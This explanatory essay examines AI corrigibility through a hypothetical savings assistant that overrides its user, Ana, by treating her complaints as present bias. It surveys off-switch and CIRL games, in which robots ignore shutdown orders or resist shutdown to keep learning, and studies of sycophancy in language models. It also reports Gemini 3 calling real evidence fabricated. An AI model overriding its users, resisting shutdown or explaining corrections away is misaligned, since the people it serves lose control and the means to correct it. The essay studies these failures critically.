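In the savings lock example, suppose the assistant considers promising to release the money if Ana complains this month. We use the complaint rates from the previous section and stakes of 10 either way. The assistant has a 10% chance of being wrong, and Ana would complain 80% of the time if it were, so it expects her to prevent 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 of harm. If it thinks there is a 75% chance that she is biased, it expects her to complain 62.5% of the time even when it is right, which would block 0.9 × 0.625 × 10 = 5.6 of benefit, so it won't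 make the promise. Without that suspicion, the blocked benefit would be 0.9, close to the 0.8 of harm prevented, and the decision would be close.

Wängberg and colleagues observe that the robot and the human can conflict even though the robot's only aim is her good. If it thinks she is too irrational to judge what is good for her, it won't want to let her decide.

### What a hundred letters change

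In practice the assistant already has Ana's complaint. At the same stakes, keeping the lock is initially worth +8 and releasing the money is worth 0. If the assistant never considered bias, one complaint would reduce the lock's value to +0.6 and a second to −7.5, so the assistant would release the money after the second complaint.

When *q*, the probability of a lasting bias if the assistant is right, is 0.75, one complaint reduces the value only to +7.5. Further complaints can't reduce it below about +7.4, however many she sends, because the assistant's estimated probability that it is wrong can never rise above 0.129. Since her complaints can't change the decision, they give the assistant no useful information, and it would have no reason even to count them.

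Unequal stakes can change the decision. Suppose that keeping the lock would gain Ana 10 if the assistant is right, but would cost her more than 10 if it is wrong. Before she complains, the assistant should release the money only if that cost is above 90. However many complaints she sends, this threshold never falls below 67.5. If she needs her car to get to work and would lose her job without it, the cost might be that high, and the assistant should give her the money even while believing that she is probably biased. But the assistant also has to estimate the cost, and if it takes her request for an impulse, it will probably judge the cost to be small.

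Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have another way to describe what is lost here. If the human presses the switch at random, regardless of whether the action is good for her, then the robot learns no more from being switched off than it would from a lightning strike. Waiting for her can't then be better than the robot's own best guess. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they write the advantage of waiting as

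σ² × (how strongly her decision responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrules the robot).

The first term is the benefit of Ana's knowledge, which is larger when the robot is less certain. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random. Under the persistent-bias hypothesis, Ana complains as often when the lock is good for her as when it is bad, so the first term is zero.

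Their own model of human error assumes a "noisily rational" human, who is more reliable when more is at stake. At one setting of their formula, she errs 45% of the time when the action is worth 1 or −1 to her, 12% at 10 or −10, and less than 2% at 20 or −20. A robot with this model would therefore take an objection to a large loss seriously. But a lasting bias needn't weaken as the stakes rise, so an assistant that attributes Ana's letter to present bias could discount it just as heavily with her whole pension at stake.

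Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but this would also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it wait more and do less good, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### The case for disobedience

People already use machines that don't do exactly what they are told. When a slow network makes a shared cursor jitter, some software displays the path the user probably intended. Some robot arms similarly follow the motion the operator seems to want instead of every unsteady input. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) discuss such systems in *Should Robots be Obedient?* and add that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

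In the model, a human orders an action in each round, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Every action has several features, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of them. For a savings assistant, the features might include interest earned and cash left on hand, and the weights would represent how much Ana cares about each. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot doesn't know the weights and has to infer them from the human's orders.

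Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible version of this robot, which acts on its average estimate of the weights given every order so far, never does worse on average than one that obeys blindly. It can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. They also prove that it obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns her weights, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her.

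The robot can make better choices than the human because it combines evidence from many of her decisions, so her random mistakes largely cancel out. If Ana has kept her rent money separate for years and one night accidentally sends it to her holiday fund, an assistant could stop the transfer based on her earlier orders, whereas forcing it to obey would leave her without her rent.

In each round of the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each with ten features. The simulations drew the features and the weights the human placed on them at random. The robot estimated those weights by maximum likelihood, picking the ones that made the human's orders most probable, with no prior assumptions about what people want. It produced more value for her than a robot that always obeyed, and it obeyed less as it learned. The less rational the human was, the more the robot eventually gained by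 disobeying, but those gains took longer to appear because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted.

This is a strong argument against building an AI that obeys every order. If we could be sure that Ana's assistant modeled her correctly, making it obey her would lead to worse results for her, and the only benefit would be control. A correct model would also take into account any wish she had to keep that control.

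The guarantee depends on the model being correct, however. Suppose the assistant believes that it is right about the lock 90% of the time and that Ana errs 40% of the time, when the true figures are 60% and 20%. The formulas from the simple case give these expected values:

| | Keep the lock | Let Ana decide |
|---|---|---|
| By the assistant's figures | +8 | +5 |
| By the true figures | +2 | +4 |

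The assistant would expect to gain 3 by overriding her and would actually lose 2. Nothing in its calculation would reveal the loss.

### Missing features and wrong error rates

Milli and colleagues tested a robot whose model left out something the human cares about. The robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than if it had obeyed blindly. When they instead added features that didn't matter to the human, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model. It still did better than a blindly obedient robot, and eventually learned to ignore the irrelevant features. They conclude that designers who are unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

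A robot can't attribute an order to a feature that its model leaves out. If the assistant's model doesn't include urgent repair bills, the assistant has to explain Ana's request with the features it does have, and may conclude that the best explanation is a mistake.

A robot will judge some orders to be mistaken no matter how it weights the features. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to release half her money, and the assistant's model assigns one fixed value to each available dollar and one to each locked dollar. Unless those two values are equal, the best choice is always to release everything or nothing, so the assistant won't release half. Yet her request makes sense, because the first few hundred dollars would pay the garage and the rest could stay in savings.

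The robot can also be wrong about how often the human errs. Milli and colleagues found that this doesn't affect the maximum-likelihood robot in their model, because changing the assumed error rate multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number and so leaves its ranking of the actions unchanged. It can affect the theoretically best robot, which weighs the human's orders against its prior estimate of what she wants. If that robot thinks she chooses almost at random, it follows the prior estimate when the two conflict.

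The maximum-likelihood robot is also at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot of this kind. An assistant with a strong prior belief that people save too little might refuse Ana's first instruction, while a maximum-likelihood assistant would follow it if some set of weights could justify it.

This protection covers only the amount of random error. If Ana does have a lasting present bias, a maximum-likelihood assistant will mistake it for a preference for having money now and help her overspend. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't noisily rational. They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers make them err on the side of obedience, for instance by having them obey every order at first.

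### Private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and show that an AI may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose aims it shares.

In their example, an AI helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy code (made for 1.0) or modern code (made for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

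| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an expected value of +1 over all four cases. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to +7/4, because legacy code does little damage on the wrong version and the human knows that any question concerns modern code.

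So a robot may bypass someone it considers rational because it knows something she doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Ana's assistant has her bank records but not her garage bill. If it mistook those records for all the relevant facts, it would wrongly conclude that it never needed to ask her.

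Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example, the human sees only whether her version begins with 1 or 2, and the best policy is for the AI always to ask. If she can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the best policy has the AI run one type of code without asking. Giving the AI less information, or letting it send her more messages, can also reduce its deference. If both play optimally, extra information or messages never lower the expected value. But the payoffs may not capture everything a person wants, as Garber and colleagues warn, and could easily leave out a wish to be asked first.

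The human may also fail to object because she doesn't know enough. Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that its planned grasp will probably topple the stack. The human operator can't see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, and values the grasp at +430 if it is safe and −840 if it isn't, so its expected value to her is +49 and she would let it proceed. Asking her carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack falls.

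If the operator knew that the robot asked only when it had found a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the grasp. She erred because she lacked information that the robot could have given her. Similarly, if Ana's assistant thinks she has overlooked how little she will have at seventy, it could show her the projection and see whether she still wants the money before it decides to overrule her.

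### Uncertainty and its limits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the robot's uncertainty as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), the robot learns the human's preferences from her messages. She says which of two options she prefers, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and sometimes makes mistakes when the two are close. The robot then decides whether to carry out a new option, do nothing or let her choose. Benavoli and colleagues consider this model of human error more realistic than that of Wängberg and colleagues, in which a fallible human sometimes pursues the opposite of what she wants.

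They prove that when the human can err, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In 1,000 simulations with 30 messages each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. If Ana's assistant stored the conclusion that she should save 15% of her salary, with no margin of error, it would behave the same way. If deferring has any downside, such as taking up Ana's time, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational human.

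An assistant won't defer here unless it is uncertain, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. The assistant that gives itself a 12.9% chance of being wrong still keeps the money.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that people have no reason to mislead a robot that is trying to help them, at least when they deal with it repeatedly. Their model assumes that both sides know how the robot will interpret a message and that its assumptions about the person's errors are right. Ana can't be sure of either. Once she realises that the assistant discounts her complaints, she has a reason to exaggerate, for example by calling an ordinary bill an emergency. If the assistant finds out, it will have better grounds for distrusting her than it had before.

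The threshold from the simple case may not hold when several AIs are involved. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each act alone or ask for human supervision. When the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, under some conditions one of them sought supervision more as the human became less rational. If one assistant managed Ana's savings and another her spending, a lower opinion of her judgment could therefore make one of them consult her more often.

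In all of these games, the robot defers only when it calculates that deferring will turn out better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead makes compliance with shutdown a design requirement. Blocking a shutdown the human has ordered must always be a worse choice for the robot than some alternative, and so must causing a shutdown she hasn't ordered. A robot that met the first condition would comply no matter how often it thought she was wrong. This would help Ana only if the designers treated her message as a shutdown order for the lock, rather than as more evidence about what she wants.

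## Why wanting to be corrected may not repair the fault

If Ana's assistant wanted to be corrected, designers might not have to force it to comply. Even if it is wrong about how much she wants to save, it could know that she would like it to be right. It would then welcome her complaints, learn from them and serve her better.

Christiano argued along these lines in a 2017 post, also called *Corrigibility*. He uses the word broadly, for AI systems that help people find and fix the systems' mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Most agents, he writes, would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so an error in those preferences would persist. A corrigible agent would prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it is slightly wrong about what the overseer prefers, it knows that the overseer would want its approximation to "get better rather than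 worse".

If an AI wanted to be corrected, small errors in its values would shrink. Christiano compares such an AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points that lead to the same place. The designers would only have to start the AI somewhere in the basin, without getting its values exactly right.

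The argument relies on meta-preferences, such as Ana's wish that the assistant fix its mistakes about her. This wish is probably easier to learn than how she would weigh dinners now against comfort at seventy. Christiano thinks an AI doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, and he expects such predictions to improve as AI gets smarter.

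### Where the repair loop breaks

For a complaint to repair an error, Ana has to notice the error and complain, and the assistant has to take her complaint as a sign that it may be wrong and revise its estimate. Wanting correction makes the assistant willing to revise. But if it attributes her complaint to present bias, it won't revise, because it doesn't think she has corrected anything. Similarly, a doctor can sincerely want to hear about a drug's side effects and still keep prescribing it because she believes anxiety causes every symptom her patients report.

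Knowing Ana's meta-preferences doesn't solve this. She wants the assistant to improve its estimate of her values, but the assistant uses its bias model to judge what would be an improvement. If it attributes her letter to bias, it will conclude that believing the letter would make the estimate worse, and that Ana would want it to discount the letter.

A more specific meta-preference would be harder to get around. Ana could tell the assistant to release the money whenever she asks twice, a week apart, whatever it thinks of her reasons. The assistant could follow this rule without deciding why she complained. But an assistant that looks for her reflective wishes behind everything she says might not accept the rule as stated, and might attribute it to present bias too.

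Christiano avoids much of this difficulty because his AI has a different target. The "act-based" agents he has in mind follow the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that they be corrigible. When she presses the off button, such an agent turns off because she wants it to, without treating the button as evidence about anything else. In one version, the agent predicts how happy the overseer would say she was with each possible action. An assistant like this would predict that Ana would be unhappy if it kept the lock, so it would release the money, however it explained her unhappiness.

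Ana's assistant aims at what she would want on reflection, and Christiano doesn't claim that his basin extends to such a system. He warns that if an AI is corrigible only because corrigibility serves long-term values it shares with its overseer, a slight difference in values would make them adversaries and "totally break corrigibility". He says this can also happen in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, if the AI infers values slightly different from those the overseer would reach on reflection. He thinks this is quite likely, because the AI's model will inevitably be misspecified, meaning it has the wrong form or leaves out the truth.

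### Which errors a complaint can repair

Many of the assistant's errors would still be repaired by a letter from Ana, while others would survive any number of letters.

| The assistant's initial error | What Ana's complaints do |
|---|---|
| It thinks she wants to save 20% of her salary, when she wants to save 10% | Bring the estimate down, if the assistant had considered 10% possible |
| It doesn't know about her garage bill | Correct the error, if she mentions the bill and the assistant has a place for it in its model |
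| It thinks a bias affects her at random in three months out of four | Correct the error slowly, as the complaints add up |
| It thinks a lasting bias makes her object | Make the assistant surer of the bias |
| It doesn't count a customer's messages as corrections | Nothing |

Two assistants can want correction equally and start with almost the same beliefs, yet only one may be inside the basin. Take the assistant that starts out 90% sure of the lock, with equal stakes either way. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana has a lasting bias, given that it is right about the lock, it will release the money after her third complaint. If it puts that chance at 12%, it never will, because her complaints, however many she makes, can only raise the probability that the lock is wrong to just below one half.

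Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, warns that the overseer may be wrong about her own values. People can give too much weight to the ideology of their day. Their meta-preferences can be bad too, for instance if they have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or choose advisers who tell them they are right. A corrigible AI could help such people keep their mistakes. Dai therefore thinks that anyone who calls a corrigible AI safe has to assume that human values, too, have a broad basin of attraction. But if they do, an AI that tried to learn human values directly could also start slightly wrong and improve, so corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

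One reader replied that the basin is probably thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. The reader imagines an AI that searches its own reasoning for mistakes, using its current best guess about what counts as one. If that guess starts out good enough, the AI may remove mistakes faster than it adds them. But with an error theory of judgment, the fault is in the guess itself. If the assistant wrongly counts Ana's objections as mistakes, each attempt to improve may make it better at discounting them. It could therefore recover more easily from errors about what percentage she wants to save than from errors about when to believe her.

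Another reader defended corrigibility, arguing that it reduces the risk of making wrong values permanent, whereas an AI that learns values directly may lock in its best guess. Dai answered that people could examine the meta-preferences such an AI had learned and might see that they weren't safe. With Ana's assistant, an engineer could read the bias model and notice that it attributes every complaint to bias. The assistant couldn't learn this from any letter Ana wrote.

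This kind of repair depends on engineers finding the fault. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects them to fix all the faults they can detect and still leave serious ones in place. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They will find the leaks there, but they have to work out from theory what a storm will do to a ship after ten years at sea. Engineers have little theory of this kind for AI. They can train away a bad behaviour when they see it, but often can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test.

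Two of Gillen's examples from human psychology fit Ana's assistant well. Someone who consults an imagined mentor only when the mentor knows more will eventually stop doing so. And someone who knows the mentor's biases and blind spots can avoid whatever the mentor would notice, while still doing things the mentor would reject on reflection.

Gillen concludes that this route to a corrigible AI is "near guaranteed to fail". That is a strong claim to base on imagining how hypothetical designs might fail, and he acknowledges that searching for flaws this way could make him overestimate the risk. He also agrees that each fault engineers fix improves the odds of success somewhat.

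### When the AI has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. This suggests that it will stop deferring once it has learned what she knows, or thinks it has. Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, describes an AI with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, which suggests that the blue theory is wrong. The AI could pick one of the other two theories and be wrong half the time, or make a mixture and get half the value. It may do better to let the programmer switch it off, since people will then pursue what they actually want. The more theories it has left, the worse its own guess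 will be and the stronger its reason to defer.

But the AI can instead resist, find out that people's favourite colour is red, and fill the universe with red paperclips. By its own standards, this is better than deferring. People wanted neither paperclips nor staples, but none of the AI's theories included that possibility.

Here is how this could happen to Ana, using made-up numbers. Suppose the assistant thinks she is equally likely to care most about security or about freedom. The right plan is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, so a guess is worth 5 on average. If the assistant hands her the account, she will choose the right plan but manage it less well, which is worth 8. So if the assistant has to decide today, it should defer to her. But suppose it can keep control while it studies her, and then carry out the right plan. If studying her reduces the value by 1, this is worth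 9, and the assistant no longer has a reason to hand over the account.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives an example in which an AI ignores a human's order to shut off. The game lasts 100 rounds, and the AI can propose action A, worth −1 to the human in each round, or action B, worth +1. It doesn't know these values. It proposes A, and the human tells it to shut off. If there were only one round, it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it infers from the order that A is bad, but disobeys it and stays on to ask about B.

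The post repairs this game by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but keeps the AI running. If she says "shut off" instead, the AI can infer that none of its actions would help her, so it has no reason to stay on. This works only if the AI trusts her to pick the right answer. If it knows she sometimes orders a shutdown by mistake, it may ignore her again.

### Is full updating really the problem?

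Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, has defended assistance games, another name for CIRL. In comments that Alexander published, he says the AI in the paperclip story could be so sure of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out everything else people might want. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that if its final estimate left people with only 0.1% less than they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

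Yudkowsky replies that an AI will stop deferring, even while uncertain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of collecting. If it can foresee reaching that point, it already has a reason to protect itself from shutdown. He also doubts that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up close to human values. Alexander doesn't take a side, but thinks the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

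Some defenders of uncertainty as a safeguard go further than Russell and deny that full updating is a problem in itself. They argue that if the AI considers the truth among its possibilities and has updated correctly, then it is correct in believing that shutting it down would leave people worse off. In the figures above, Ana gets 9 instead of 8. On this view, the trouble comes from a model that leaves out the truth, or from competition that favours AIs that act effectively over AIs with accurate beliefs.

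That diagnosis seems right, but it removes much of the appeal of uncertainty. Uncertainty had seemed to let designers build a safe AI without first writing a learning rule that reaches the right answer. If the AI eventually acts on whatever its rule concludes, designers still need the right rule, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that they can't derive it from a record of human behaviour alone. Designers might manage for a while if AIs remain far from having learned all they can, or if research on human error keeps pace with AIs.

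Suppose Ana cares most about helping her brother, which the assistant hasn't considered. Then neither of its plans is worth anything to her. The assistant expects a value of 9 from keeping control, but achieves −1 once the study is subtracted. Giving her the account might still have been worth 8.

Others think it is unreasonable to want permanent deference at all, because a rational agent would have to let people change their minds forever without ever concluding that they were confused or untruthful. They expect an AI that reasons well to keep listening as long as people correct it with good reason. If it had thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that people who seem frightened and clear-headed would try to shut it down, and they did, it should suspect that it had missed a hypothesis.

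This would protect people when their objections surprise the AI. But the assistant that gives Ana a 75% chance of bias expects her to complain in nearly two months out of three before she has written anything, and more often after each letter. It has no reason to look for a missing hypothesis, because its existing hypotheses explain her letters.

### Uncertainty inside a wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to test what happens when the AI's model contains an error. In the first game, the AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and tells the AI which action to take, but the AI decides whether to follow the order.

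There is a 10% chance that a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so that the AI values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

| | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty AI values it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty AI is uncertain about θ but can't learn anything about it from the human's orders. The risky action is better under its formula whether θ is 0 or 1, so it expects her to order that action in both cases. It treats an order to play safe as a random slip and takes the risky action whatever she orders.

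The AI is faulty 10% of the time and θ is 1 half the time, so there is a 5% chance of losing 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no orders the human gives can make the expected value positive. The best it can be is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the AI has started on the risky path. The faulty AI compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on, so the expected value is still negative. If the designers hard-code the AI to obey, the human can get an average of +0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid the place where she can give the order.

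In further versions, Carey keeps the hard-coded shutdown, lets the AI avoid that place, and varies the AI's reward for shutting down. If the reward is large, the AI shuts down even when nothing is wrong with it, and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the AI would expect from carrying on, small differences decide its choice. When avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, it lets the human use the button. When avoiding the button would leave it slightly better off, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it does so, and the large loss is possible again.

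These games don't estimate how often real systems will fail, because Carey chose the numbers. If the chance of a sign error were 1% instead of 10%, the best expected value of the first game would be about +1.25. But the games do show why a reassuring theorem from Milli and colleagues doesn't apply here. According to the theorem, a robot never does worse on average by departing from orders if it draws correct conclusions from them. Carey's faulty AI draws the wrong conclusions because it interprets orders with a formula that it never doubts, so its beliefs about θ won't converge on the truth. An error in its prior beliefs, or in how it discounts the future, could have a similar effect.

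Ana's assistant might be unsure whether her present bias is mild or severe, and whether she should save 10% or 20% of her salary. It could report this uncertainty honestly and look humble. But if the lock is good for her in every case the assistant considers, its uncertainty gives it no reason to open the account.

Milli and colleagues suggested a way for a robot to detect a faulty model. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are accurate, it begins to act on its own judgment, and otherwise it keeps obeying. Carey describes an AI that would pass this test and still fail the human. The human repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the AI's model treats them as a single action, and the AI does the worse one when it acts on its own. It predicts her orders perfectly during the trial and does the wrong thing afterwards.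 If the better action was shutting down, it would ignore every shutdown order while believing that it agreed with her.

The savings assistant could pass such a trial without confusing two actions. Its theory of present bias correctly predicts that Ana will ask for her money in most months. If it counted those predictions as proof that it understood her, her complaints would help it qualify to stop obeying her.

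## What current language models do when people contradict them

Ana's assistant is imaginary, but people argue every day with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The models' responses give some idea of how much of her problem already exists.

Suppose a chatbot correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a user insists that it's Sydney. The chatbot might apologise and agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to put siding with the user ahead of accuracy. If the chatbot instead wrongly answers Sydney and the user corrects it, the chatbot might repeat its answer, or reply that the user is too emotional or is trying to trick it.

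Only a reply about the user's state of mind resembles what happened to Ana. To explain an objection away, a model needs at least a crude theory of the person it is talking to, which it doesn't need in order to give in or repeat itself.

### Giving way and holding on

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same model can both hold to its first answer too strongly and give it up too easily when contradicted. They asked it which of two figures was the latitude of a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then told it that a second model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, had given the same answer or the other one, or they left the second model's answer blank. The first model could then keep or change its answer. The second model didn't exist, so the researchers could set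 its advice and accuracy. In half the conditions the first model could see its original answer, and in the rest "xx" replaced it.

Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its initial answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the model its initial answer also made it overconfident. Even without any advice, its confidence ended up about 21 percentage points too high.

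When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it switched in 85% of the trials where the advice contradicted it. On average, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem would justify, while advice that agreed with it changed its confidence by about the right amount. For example, if a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to 37%, and it would switch.

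When an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question disagreed with Gemma, the model usually changed its answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%. Such an adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have had no effect.

In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answer stays visible, so the two biases work against each other. When Gemma's earlier answer was visible and the advice contradicted it, Gemma switched answers in 39% of trials, and its confidence ended up only about 9 points too high. GPT-4o also showed both biases. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, which may behave differently.

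Ana's assistant gives objections too little weight, whereas Gemma gave opposing advice too much. The researchers also told Gemma how reliable the adviser was, so it didn't have to come up with its own explanation for the disagreement. The adviser was also not a user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user "are not interchangeable", so the results may not carry over to someone arguing with a chatbot.

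Users can get models to change their answers, though. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos. After each answer, the researchers either asked "Are you sure?", expressed disbelief at such a basic mistake, or combined an emotional reproach with a flat denial that the answer was right. One model, Qwen3-VL, became less accurate with each increase in pressure, although disbelief alone contains no information about the video. A friendly manner may make this worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

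A sycophantic savings assistant would release Ana's money as soon as she sounded annoyed, even in the week of the summer sales, when she had asked it not to.

### Facts and wishes

Tests of sycophancy usually have a right answer that doesn't depend on the user. If a user rejects a correct latitude without giving a reason, the model should generally keep its answer. But when the question is what Ana wants, her "no" is some of the best evidence available, even without a reason. A developer could remove much of a model's sycophancy by training it to keep its answer whenever a user objects without new facts. If the model then did the same with people's wishes, it would discount Ana's first message.

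*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests facts and wishes separately. In some of its tests, a simulated user writes a paragraph containing one false claim, and a model scores well if it corrects the claim. In others, the user states a very unusual value and has to choose between that value and an ordinary benefit such as money. For example, a user who loves palindromes might prefer a salary of $45,654 to one of $50,000. The model scores well in these tests if it accepts the preference and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers the user towards the money.

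Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models. Anthropic's models supported human agency the most overall but the least on the tests of unusual values. A model's support for a person's control over her own life evidently depends on which aspect of it is tested.

These tests come closer to Ana's case than the latitude questions do, but each ends after the model's first reply, so the user never objects to it. The model also only advises, so the user can still take the lower salary. Someone about to give up more than $4,000 a year for a palindrome might welcome a question about it. Sturgeon and colleagues chose such odd values partly to avoid triggering safety refusals, and a model that challenges a preference for palindromes might accept a more familiar one, such as wanting money sooner. Language models also wrote the users' messages and scored the replies, although the researchers compared scores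 from four leading models and, for some replies, from 468 people.

In an earlier test, *Right vs. Right* (2024) asked models to choose between two defensible values, then added a stated preference for the value the model had not chosen to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its choice 83.1% of the time and GPT-4o 71.0%. The percentages don't show whether GPT-4o kept its choice in the other 29% of cases because it treated the stated preference as mistaken or because it failed to apply it.

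Evidence from medical ethics points the other way. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) found that most models did better on questions about patient autonomy than on questions about beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good. The gap could be small. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 0.773 on autonomy and 0.745 on beneficence. The models often put a patient's choice ahead of the best medical outcome, which the researchers count as a weakness but which would reassure someone in Ana's position.

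They also found that further training on medical material could substantially improve performance on beneficence, probably because that material emphasises good clinical practice and patients' well-being. Training Ana's assistant on financial planners' advice might similarly make it more concerned with her old age. These scores don't show whether it would then listen to her less.

### Do models expect people to be rational?

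An assistant is unlikely to blame an objection on present bias unless it expects people to be biased. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, and compared the predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems. A simple rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. An even chance of $120 or nothing has an expected value of $60, so someone following the rule would choose it over a certain $50, though many people would take the $50.

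When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with this rule at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. People's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o made less rational predictions that were closer to what people had done.

A second experiment tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models compared 47 choices someone had made between groups of candies and judged which showed a stronger liking for a particular candy. Taking one candy instead of two others, for instance, suggests a strong liking for it. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. The two were similar because people also treat others as rational when they interpret their choices.

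A model like this would probably take Ana's request at face value and infer that she wants the money. But Liu and colleagues gave the models no way to answer that a choice was a mistake, and no prior information about what the person valued. Ana's assistant already has an estimate of her values. If it expects her to act rationally on those values, her request will contradict that expectation, and it will have to doubt either the estimate or her rationality. The candy experiment doesn't test which it would doubt.

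Later work broadly supports the finding, with some exceptions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models play the part of participants in business experiments and found that, on average, their decisions were closer to the best ones than real participants' decisions were. In one experiment, participants forecast a series of numbers. The best forecast ignores the latest jump if the series is stable, but moves 94% of the way towards it if the series is unstable. People moved 59% of the way in the stable series and 89% in the unstable one. The models moved less than people in both, which made them more rational than people in the stable series but less rational in the unstable one.

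*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. That result is about the models' own choices, and a model could choose rationally while predicting that people will choose irrationally.

So the models in these experiments mostly overestimated how rational people are. This may make them less likely to attribute a user's objection to bias, but perhaps only if nobody suggests that explanation. A developer could easily mention present bias in a savings assistant's instructions, and none of these experiments shows how the model would then respond to a complaint.

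### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day early. The model wouldn't believe him when he told it the year was 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the* says he showed the model news articles and images from 2025, which it called fabrications. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

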